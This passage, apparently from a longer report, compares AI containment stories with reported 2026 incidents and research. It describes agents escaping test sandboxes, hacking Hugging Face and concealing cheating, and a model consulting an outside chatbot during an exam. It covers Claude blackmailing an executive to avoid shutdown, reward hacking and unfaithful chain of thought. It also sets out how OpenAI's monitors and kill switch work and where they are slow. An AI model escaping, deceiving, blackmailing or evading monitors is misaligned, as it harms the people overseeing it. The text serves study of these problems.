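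### Who brings up the films?

Most film references in the debate over these bills come from people writing about them. Yona's legal commentary on the AI Kill Switch Act, *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident* (2026), begins with the *Terminator* films. Fox News ran Miller's report on Kennedy's bill, *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (2026), under a headline about "'Terminator' fears". Neither Kennedy nor Paul mentions a film in the exchange that The Express Tribune reports. Kennedy talks about AI that improves itself until people can't control it, and Paul about the cost to ordinary businesses.

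Opponents can use films too. In *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, Charles (2026) presents the AI Kill Switch Act as a way for the government to shut down technology "on a whim". The title suggests that the bill's supporters have mistaken fiction for reality. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss a real concern because it resembles a fictional plot. That would explain why a critic might choose such a title, but it doesn't show whether the title persuades anyone.

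Sanders comes closest to using fiction himself. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a Senate speech from February 2026, he said that some well-informed people expect AI to become smarter than humans before long, an idea "once seen as science fiction". He mentions fiction mainly to say that the danger is no longer fictional. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), when he announced his bill that September, he referred to a real attack in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents were looking for answers to their assignment, and they tried to hide their cheating.

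These are a few examples from one year. A count of film references in speeches and hearings would show whether politicians are usually this restrained, but it would miss any influence that came through the experts who advise them. Some of those experts' predecessors were open about what they had read. In a 1951 talk, the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that machines would eventually take control "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*". In a BBC broadcast the same year, he mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments to keep machines subservient. The AI workers whose warning opens the analysis of SB 1047 may have picked up similar ideas from films when they were young. They may also be right about the danger, and a legislative record wouldn't show where they first heard of it.

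## What do the stories get right and wrong about controlling AI?

During 2026, several companies reported that their AI systems had escaped the environments where staff were testing them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has also described in some detail how it stops a model. Readers can now use these accounts to compare the plots of containment stories with real events.

### Escapes from the test environment

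The best-known case is the July 2026 attack that Sanders mentioned when he announced his bill. OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards to see everything they could do. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and Hugging Face's. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

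An article from Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), also mentions similar incidents involving systems from Anthropic and Meta. At Meta, an outside testing company made a setup error, and a model still in development reached the internet and hacked someone else's system.

In *Demon Seed*, Proteus gets out of the laboratory through a terminal that its designer has forgotten. Meta's model later got out in a similar way, through a testing firm's mistake. Neither had to charm a guard, as Ava does in *Ex Machina*.

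### One machine in one room

The COS runs on a mainframe that Mulder can walk up to. But a language model consists of its weights, and a company can run copies of them on many computers at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has put 10,000 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 covers the document at length in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

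Much other AI is even harder to identify as a single object. *The stories we all tell about technology* (2017), from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, contrasts the human-like machines of fiction with AI that is part of larger systems. Its examples are software that helps doctors detect breast cancer and software that helps emergency services respond to floods. Nobody could destroy such a system by storming one room, and most people would not want it destroyed.

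Containment still matters, though. While OpenAI trains a new model, it keeps the model off the internet behind nested barriers. These limit what each program can access, separate it from the computer it runs on, and cut the whole group of computers off from the outside. The company relies on these barriers because it can't yet count on the model to behave well.

OpenAI then lets the model out of containment on purpose. Staff start using it for their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI regards this as a big change in risk, and from then on it relies less on containment and more on the model's training and on monitoring what the model does. The last stage is release to the public. For a company, these steps are the purpose of the work, because a contained model is of little use to customers, though a film would treat each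 one as the catastrophe.

### Malice

In the July incident, the models were trying to cheat on their assignment, and nothing OpenAI has published about it suggests that they hated anyone. On 20 September another OpenAI agent, working on a training exercise that involved searching for information, found a limited way onto the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot, much like a pupil phoning a friend during an exam.

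Developers call this kind of behaviour reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training strengthens whatever scored well, including shortcuts. A model can do damage this way without a grudge if its goal differs a little from what its developers meant and it has enough skill to get past obstacles.

Some stories show fairly well how an AI can cause harm because its instructions were flawed. The robots in "With Folded Hands" do what their maker told them and make everyone miserable. HAL has conflicting orders, and *Expert views about missing AI narratives* quotes an academic who called its murders "an error of specification". The COS, which announces "Program executed" when a man falls to his death, is a poorer guide to this problem.

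That openness may mislead people more than the malice does. Viewers can usually tell what a fictional machine is up to, because it tells somebody or the camera moves in on a glowing red light. OpenAI's monitors have to infer a model's aims from its actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. But as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out, research by Anthropic and others has found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real aims. OpenAI says it has designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to lie in their chain of thought.

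### A single decisive shutdown

In September, OpenAI's monitoring system detected the agent's messages to the chatbot within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into them three minutes later. But the job ran for about two and a half hours before it stopped.

A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had set out a procedure for the company's most serious alerts. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If that rule covered the September alert, the teams missed the deadline by a wide margin.

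OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described a faster switch, software of the same name that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt a job. The delay exists because the computers store their permission to run for a short time before checking it again. Engineers are trying to eliminate the delay.

OpenAI's Control Room also avoids the weakest point in "Ghost in the Machine", where the COS has to run the virus that kills it. Control Room acts on the equipment that produces the model's output, so it doesn't need the model, or the program a researcher wrote around it, to cooperate. If Control Room itself breaks down, the models stop as well.

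This is a better off-switch than most fictional engineers build, but it has limits. The 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to stop the job, and in September that decision seems to have taken most of the time. The switch also covers OpenAI's own research computers, so it couldn't stop a copy running on somebody else's.

Characters in containment stories rarely do what OpenAI did next, which was to stop, fix the containment and carry on. Dr Chandra, who repairs HAL in *2010*, is about the only one who tries. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, looked for the cause, added new blocks in two independent layers, and started again. In August it had already announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and it was still holding back its largest planned run.

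The pauses show that a shutdown can be routine and reversible, but not that the repairs were good enough or that OpenAI was right to start again after eleven days. Most of what the public knows about the repairs comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in appearing careful.

### The lone hero, and the money

No one person does this work. An internal advisory group can review OpenAI's decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. After the July incident, the security company CrowdStrike helped with the investigation, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports. Any employee can propose that the company make an incident public.

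Much of the work of controlling AI is paperwork, which is hard to imagine in an action film. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any major run of reinforcement learning. It would like these documents to grow into "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments used in the aviation and nuclear industries, but admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI.

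OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. "The War Machines" is closer to this than *The X-Files*, because the Doctor reprograms one of WOTAN's own machines and turns it against WOTAN. He is lucky that the reprogramming works, but OpenAI will need a way to know that its guard models are reliable.

In the stories, a hero risks his life to stop an AI, whereas a company that stops its own machines loses time and money. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Its rivals didn't have to wait, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that Anthropic had argued only days before that its own safeguards were solid enough to continue without a pause.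 Both companies were preparing to sell shares on the stock market. OpenAI has since called for shared rules for all the leading developers, and *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises its reason, which is that a company that holds back alone can fall behind the others.

"Ghost in the Machine" gets the financial incentive backwards. Drake wants to shut down the COS to save money, but money is more often a reason to keep an AI running. *R.U.R.* is more realistic, because its managers keep filling orders for robots.

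### Destruction that is final

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, made the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro public on 4 November 2026, as Sebastian Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Anyone who has downloaded them has the whole model and can copy it again. Even if Moonshot took its own file down the next day, those copies would remain, and Moonshot couldn't repair a fault in them.

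The last-minute hint that the machine survived has held up better than any other part of these stories, though it looks like a gimmick in most of them. Writers were mostly wrong about how the machine would get out. In *The Adolescence of P-1* and *Gridiron*, the programs escape by their own efforts, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro's makers gave it away. They and other developers release models this way so that outsiders can study them, adapt them and run them without sending their data to anyone.

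Companies that keep their weights private could permanently delete an old model, but at least one has promised not to. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences the model had about future models. Its reasons included users who miss a particular model, researchers who may want to study old ones, the possibility that models have interests of their own, and tests in which some of its models had acted badly to avoid being replaced.

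This makes "retirement" much gentler than it is in *Blade Runner*. A retired Claude model is like HAL between *2001* and *2010*, switched off until someone has a reason to restart it. But the promise comes from a company that could change its mind or go out of business, and Anthropic also has to protect the stored files from thieves.

Mulder's kind of victory is still possible in one situation, when a single owner holds every copy of a dangerous model and wants to erase it. This is most likely before anyone outside has used the model, which is earlier than most of the stories begin.

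### The stories that nobody tells

In *Untold AI* (2018), Chris Noessel, who writes about the technology in science fiction, tried to find out what screen stories about AI leave out. He collected films and television series about AI and listed the lessons, or "takeaways", that an audience might reasonably draw from each. He then gathered manifestos by groups concerned with the future of AI, reduced them to a list of recommendations, and compared the two lists.

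His survey covered 120 titles, from *Metropolis* (1927) onwards, and 103 of them were at least partly American. On a scale from −2 for very negative to 2 for very positive, their average view of AI came out slightly below zero. Robots appeared in about 84% of the titles and AIs without a mobile body in 42%. (The two figures imply that at least 26% had both, but *Untold AI* puts the overlap at 16%, so one of the numbers must be wrong.)

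Noessel gave the label "Pure Fiction" to on-screen lessons that appeared in none of the manifestos. The poster that sums up *Untold AI* also lists 29 expert recommendations that match no lesson from the films and series in the survey. They include advice on managing risks and monitoring AI systems, which is roughly the work that OpenAI's safety staff now do.

Noessel also suggests why screenwriters get control wrong. An AI far cleverer than people would always outthink them, which leaves no plot. So writers make it less clever than they claim, or give it a weakness that the hero can exploit. If he is right, screenwriters use the single decisive shutdown mainly to make the plot work, and it is little evidence of what they believe about controlling AI.

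The study has obvious weaknesses. One man chose most of the titles, judged their tone and decided what an audience would learn from them, and he acknowledges a likely bias towards works in English. The manifestos also date from 2018 or earlier. But he published his data, so anyone who disagrees with a score can change it and see how the results change.

In the summer of 2020, Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics from computing, the social sciences, the humanities and other fields about the most common stories of AI, how these differ from reality, who tells them, and which are missing. The film they mentioned most was *The Terminator*, followed by *2001*. All the interviewees thought it unhelpful that stories show AI as either a threat or the answer to everything.

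The stories the academics found missing were mostly about AI's everyday benefits and injustices. Over half wanted more about AI in art and creative work. Others mentioned medicine, teaching, the climate, and the people police computers are most likely to flag. One pointed out that much of AI's use is in factories, farms and postal sorting, which stories seldom cover. Another accepted that, as a result, "a lot of the stories about AI are going to be boring stories."

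A few people have tried to write other kinds of stories about AI. For *Stories for the Future 2024* (2025), Stanford HAI, a university institute, invited 11 filmmakers and AI researchers to turn research papers into scenes. Every scene had to include AI, but none could be about whether AI is a person or about AI as a threat. Those two bans would rule out nearly every story discussed here.

The interviews record what experts think of the stories rather than what the stories contain, and the questions assumed that some narratives dominate. Some of the answers also look less convincing now. One scientist thought human-level AI was more a question for science fiction than something to expect, and another called the idea that AI could substitute for people "absolute nonsense". Six years later, agents are working on famous problems in mathematics and breaking into companies, and the people who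 dismissed the plot as fantasy don't seem to have predicted this much better than the people who wrote it.

### Do the stories distract from present harms?

The best-known version of this complaint comes from *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which the Royal Society published in 2018 with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. More than 150 researchers, journalists, policymakers and others took part in the four workshops behind the report. They concluded that exaggerated hopes and fears, and too many human-like robots, may lead to misinformed debate and so affect how governments fund and regulate AI. The Royal Society's announcement of the report, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), highlights *Ex Machina*, in which a man judges whether a female robot has a human-like mind, and his main qualification is that he is likely to find her attractive.

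Isabella Hermann argues that the real risks are governments and companies using AI to score, nudge, exploit and spy on people. She thinks anyone who takes conscious machines in films literally will pay less attention to these risks.

This is still unproven as a claim about the public, because none of the surveys discussed earlier tested it. Workshops and interviews can show only that many experts believe it.

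The critics have a stronger case when they say that the plot hides human responsibility. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) observes that people's decisions and assumptions are part of every stage of building, selling and governing a machine learning system. Several of Chubb's interviewees complained that films often leave out the designers, programmers and operators. The incidents of 2026 support this criticism. Somebody at OpenAI decided to run the July test with reduced safeguards, and somebody at a testing firm set up Meta's test wrongly. Describing either incident as "the AI escaped" is accurate but omits the people involved.

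Still, that criticism doesn't fit every containment story. *Ex Machina* is largely about what Nathan has done, and the plot of *Demon Seed* depends on Harris's carelessness. But these films focus on the genius and leave out the testers, the managers who set the deadlines, and the investors who want to see a product.

Defenders of the plot can reply that it draws attention to the real problem of whether a capable system will let anyone switch it off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has long illustrated this problem with a robot that fetches coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off, so it has a reason to stay on, as it would with almost any other goal.

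Russell and three colleagues, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, worked out one possible answer in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40% chance of losing her 10. If the robot goes ahead, she gains 2 points on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If it switches itself off, she gains nothing. But if it waits, and she knows which kind of action it is, she will allow a good one and switch the robot off before a bad one. She then gains 6 points on average (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0), so the robot does best by letting her decide whether to switch it off.

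The result depends on the robot being unsure what she wants. If it is certain that the action is good, it gains nothing by waiting, and if it also thinks she might press the switch by mistake, it has a reason to stop her. HAL fits the second case fairly well, because it is sure of its mission and thinks the astronauts are about to make an error. Nobody knows how to guarantee the right kind of doubt in a large language model, which is one reason companies build switches that work without the model's cooperation.

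Regulators have begun to treat loss of control over AI as an ordinary risk. The governance framework that OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union covers it alongside cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. So the plot's defenders have a good case that the stories point to a real problem. Their case that the stories help people think about that problem is weaker, because the plot attributes the machine's resistance to fear or wickedness and then lets a character overcome it with a disk.

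The two sides may also have more in common than they suppose. The Royal Society describes an analysis of subtitles from more than 100,000 films, which found that control, or the loss of it, kept coming up in those about AI. Members of the public raised the same concern when they met scientists to discuss machine learning in health care, marketing and policing. One of Chubb's interviewees worried about officials who say they can't help because "our computer system won't let us". A person rejected by a hiring program and a person who fears a rogue superintelligence both want to know who can overrule the machine. Containment stories are seldom about who can overrule a dull office system that is working as its owners intended, although the COS was one until it read Drake's memo.

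## Do the stories affect AI systems that are trained on them?

The text that companies use to train language models includes many containment stories, along with plot summaries, reviews and arguments about them. Some researchers now think AI systems misbehave partly because they learned from such stories.

### How a story gets into a model

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet. It writes by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text so far. A model trained on thousands of detective stories will tend to continue a new one with clues and a culprit. It may likewise continue a scene about a computer that someone wants to switch off in the way such scenes usually go.

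*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a character. Its developers supply an opening that introduces a helpful assistant, and the model continues as such a character would. But the conversation can change which character the model plays. Early in 2023, users coaxed Microsoft's Bing chatbot into declaring its love for them and threatening them with blackmail. Shanahan and colleagues explain that the rejected lover and the rogue AI that attacks people to protect itself are both stock characters, and that a suitable prompt can lead the model to play either one.

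On this view, a chatbot that begs not to be shut down doesn't necessarily want to survive, just as an actor playing Hamlet doesn't necessarily want revenge. But the difference between acting and wanting matters less once the chatbot can send email, because a threat can do the same harm even if the sender doesn't mean it.

After pretraining, companies train their models further to be helpful and harmless. The models then usually act as a well-behaved assistant, but this training may not cover every situation.

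### The blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic published a test that puts a model in an unfamiliar scene. *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the test of Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's models. Claude monitors the email of an invented company, Summit Bridge, and discovers that Kyle Johnson, the executive about to shut it down, is having an affair. Claude can threaten to expose him unless he cancels the shutdown.

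Models from many developers sometimes resorted to blackmail. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a public summary of its later research, Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time.

The scene closely resembles the start of "Ghost in the Machine", but the COS controls the doors, while Claude has only email and so attacks by sending a message.

### What Anthropic blames

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations in *Teaching Claude Why*, the technical account behind the summary. Anthropic might have accidentally rewarded bad behaviour while teaching Claude to behave well, or while teaching it other skills. The third possibility was that Claude's safety training had a gap, so Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

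Kutasov and colleagues think a gap in Claude's safety training is largely responsible for its behavior in the test. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which Claude had no tools such as email. In their account, Claude treats the test prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acts as it expects an AI in that story to act. They say it "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes a broader statement from the company, which blames internet text that "portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That could include news and essays as well as stories.

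This explanation fits the results of a related test about sabotaging cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scene had a name other than Claude. The name Claude seems to bring out the character that Anthropic trained. But the model still behaved badly quite often when the AI was called Claude, so the name can't be the whole explanation.

Kutasov and colleagues then tried several kinds of extra training. The first four rows of the table give an average across three tests, in which Claude could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The last row covers blackmail alone.

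| What the extra training contained | Bad behaviour before | Bad behaviour after |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes like the tests, in which the AI resists temptation | 22% | 15% |
| Similar scenes, in which the AI also explains its values | 22% | 3% |
| A larger set of scenes with explanations | 22% | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 22% | About 1% |
| Documents about Claude's principles, with stories about admirable AIs | 65% | 19% |

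Examples of the right behaviour had surprisingly little effect when they didn't include reasons. The most efficient method was training on conversations in which Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma. These matched the larger set of scenes with about one twenty-eighth as much text, although Claude doesn't face the dilemma itself. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite its answers to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

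A language model wrote the stories. Some were about an AI that follows the constitution. About 12,000 others were meant to show good "mental health", with an AI that sets boundaries, stays calm in difficult conversations and explains its reasoning as it makes decisions. Adding these to the other documents cut bad behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, though none was specifically about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the mental health content matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would work as well.

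In May 2026 Anthropic reported that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had blackmailed anyone in this test. The new methods don't fully explain that result, because Anthropic only began using them with Opus 4.5. It had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenes much like the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Newer models may also have learned about the test from published descriptions. Anthropic avoided that problem in its experiments by using models it had pretrained before publishing the test.

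In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit in two openly available models from Alibaba. They first trained the models on documents that explained a set of principles, drawing partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence, and then on short chats that followed those principles. In tests where the model handles a company's email and may be replaced, the rate of harmful behaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Neither kind of training alone reduced it nearly as much.

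A smaller experiment suggests that explanations help because they affect what a model learns from the same examples. Li and colleagues first trained one model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by love of America. They then trained both models on the same examples of those preferences. Afterwards, the first model also preferred cheaper things in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

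### Changing the text from the start

Anthropic's experiments altered models that had already learned from the usual internet text. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models from scratch so that they could control how much text about AI the training data contained. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Training used about 550 billion tokens.

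The researchers compared four mixtures of text. The first was ordinary web text. The second was web text with most documents about AI removed, including anything that mentioned HAL 9000 or Skynet. The other two combined ordinary web text with invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved either badly or well. Some of these documents imitated research papers or news articles, and others imitated science fiction or film summaries.

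They then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers, one of which was misaligned, meaning it went against what an AI's developers or users intend. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the new system follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own. The invented documents covered the situations in about two-thirds of the questions. The researchers left the other situations out of the documents to test whether any effect would carry over to new ones.

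The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer. The last column gives the results after the researchers also trained the models to be helpful and safe, and told them to be "helpful, honest, and harmless".

| Text about AI in pretraining | Covered questions | New questions | Covered questions after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
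| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding good examples made much more difference than removing bad ones, and most of the effect survived later training. It also worked when the researchers added the examples only in the last 1% of pretraining, which could save a developer the cost of training a new model from scratch.

The bad examples had a weaker effect and made no difference on new questions. Surprisingly, after later training, the model that had learned from them did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may need some examples of bad behaviour before later training can teach it what to avoid. But when they added the bad examples only late in pretraining, the model chose the misaligned answer on 67% to 74% of the questions the examples covered, and still did so on about 42% after later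 training. The timing of such text in training may therefore matter as much as the amount.

The ordinary model's 45% is less alarming than it looks, because guessing would give 50%. That model also had the strongest tendency to choose an answer by its position. The researchers asked every question with the answers in both orders, so this tendency pulls the score towards 50%. It may explain some of the difference between the ordinary model and the one trained on little AI text, rather than anything learned from fictional villains.

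The 9% is harder to explain away, though the invented documents included an average of about 2,800 good examples for each question they covered. The 6% on new questions is better evidence that the model learned something general. But the researchers trained only one model on each mixture, and choosing between two written answers is much easier than running a company's inbox. They also left reinforcement learning, which leading companies use heavily, out of the later training.

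The effect of the good examples lasted through further training on quizzes and computer code, but it did not protect the models against training on harmful advice. After the researchers trained the four models to give bad medical, risky financial or reckless sports advice, all of them became misaligned on unrelated subjects too.

In a separate comparison, Tice and colleagues found that fiction by itself helped much less than documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The fiction consisted of public domain novels rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The researchers suggest that much of a novel's text is plot and scenery, and that a small model may be unable to apply a lesson from a river journey to a decision about its own shutdown. Anthropic's stories may have worked better because they explained the AI's reasoning, because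 the models were more capable, or because the training also included documents about the constitution.

### Is fiction the cause?

Stories about good AIs reduced blackmail in Anthropic's experiments, but this doesn't show that other stories caused the problem. A remedy can work without revealing the cause, as glasses do for short sight. Advice about other people's dilemmas also reduced blackmail, and Li and colleagues got a large improvement from documents about principles.

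Fiction is also only part of what models learn about dangerous AI. Researchers, journalists and worried forum users have written a lot about machines that resist control. Tice and colleagues removed this writing along with the fiction, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Their filter caught documents that mentioned OpenAI as well as those that mentioned Skynet. If a model learned to resist shutdown from pretraining text, it may have learned this partly from the writing of people who were trying to prevent such resistance.

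Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, tried to trace language models' answers to the training text that influenced them. They estimated how much different passages contributed to an answer in which a chatbot refuses to be shut down because it enjoys "living and learning". In a small model, the most influential passages merely shared phrases with the answer, such as a talk about Spartan warriors that included the words "as long as possible". In a model with 52 billion parameters, several were about the instinct to survive or about dealings with AI systems. The researchers estimated that science fiction contributed to some of the self-preserving answers they studied, and articles about AI risk to others.

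Stories can affect a model even if they contain no AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people. In 100 of the stories, a helpful person starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. After the training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. In preliminary tests, stories about AIs did not have a significantly greater effect than stories about humans.

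The same researchers found that a chatbot copies characters who resemble it. When helpful and dismissive characters had different odd habits, the chatbot showed the helpful character's habit in about half of its conversations and the dismissive character's in about a tenth. If this holds for ordinary fiction, HAL may be a worse influence than Skynet, because HAL is courteous, knowledgeable and good at its job before it starts killing people. But the experiments used very short stories with little plot, concentrated in a small amount of extra training. In one set of experiments, mixing the stories with other text made the effect much weaker.

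The test scene may also prompt the behaviour. Few real inboxes contain both an AI's shutdown notice and a secret it could use to prevent the shutdown, and anyone who found them together in a novel would expect the secret to matter to the plot. If Claude is continuing a drama, as Kutasov and colleagues believe, the 96% blackmail rate comes from a scene that strongly resembles one, so it can't be used to estimate how often Claude would blackmail someone in an ordinary office.

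Even without stories like HAL's, a model that is good at pursuing goals could conclude that it should avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues quote a model whose instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. It wrote that being decommissioned would end its ability to do so, called blackmail an "ethical gray area" and decided to use the affair. Stuart Russell's coffee robot has the same reason to stay on. However, the model's written reasoning may not show what actually caused its behavior.

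The science fiction explanation doesn't fit the Hugging Face attack very well either, because those models were cheating, not avoiding a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

Together, the experiments are good evidence that text about AI can change how a model behaves. There is much weaker evidence that science fiction in particular taught Claude to blackmail people, because nobody has removed only the fiction from the training data and run the test again.

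### Remove the stories, or write better ones?

Tice and colleagues' results give some support for filtering, since the model trained on little text about AI chose fewer misaligned answers. Filtering could also remove details of how companies monitor their models, which would make the monitoring harder for a model to evade, but this is a stronger reason to filter technical documents than to filter stories such as *2001*.

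Filtering is a crude method, though. The filter removed more than 9% of the web text, including an article about a robot that looks for land mines and part of a podcast that advertised a networking course. Filtering added little once the researchers had included good examples, and the small advantage largely disappeared after later training. A filter for AI stories would also leave in human characters who lie, take revenge or cling to life.

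Another approach is to keep bad behaviour in the training text but label it as belonging to a separate mode. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tested this on a 120-billion-parameter model. They trained it on documents about a "quarantine" mode, in which AIs may misbehave for research, and then trained it to give risky advice in that mode. Outside the mode, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had not learned about quarantine. But openly telling a model during training to give harmful advice worked better, and the quarantine method didn't work reliably with a smaller or a larger model. Prompts resembling the quarantine instructions could also bring back the bad behaviour.

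Adding good examples to the training data has the best evidence behind it. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, it lowered scores on tests of general ability by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Anthropic has a model writing thousands of positive stories about AI, the kind the students in Budapest wanted. But Kutasov and colleagues found that a model trained on such material could give different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. It had learned about a good character without fully adopting that character as its own. Tice and colleagues also acknowledge that people with bad values could use the same method.

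None of this gives novelists or screenwriters much reason to avoid writing about murderous computers. Developers choose their models' training data and can add better examples to it without asking writers to change their stories. A chatbot trained without any mention of HAL would also be little use to someone who wanted to discuss *2001*.
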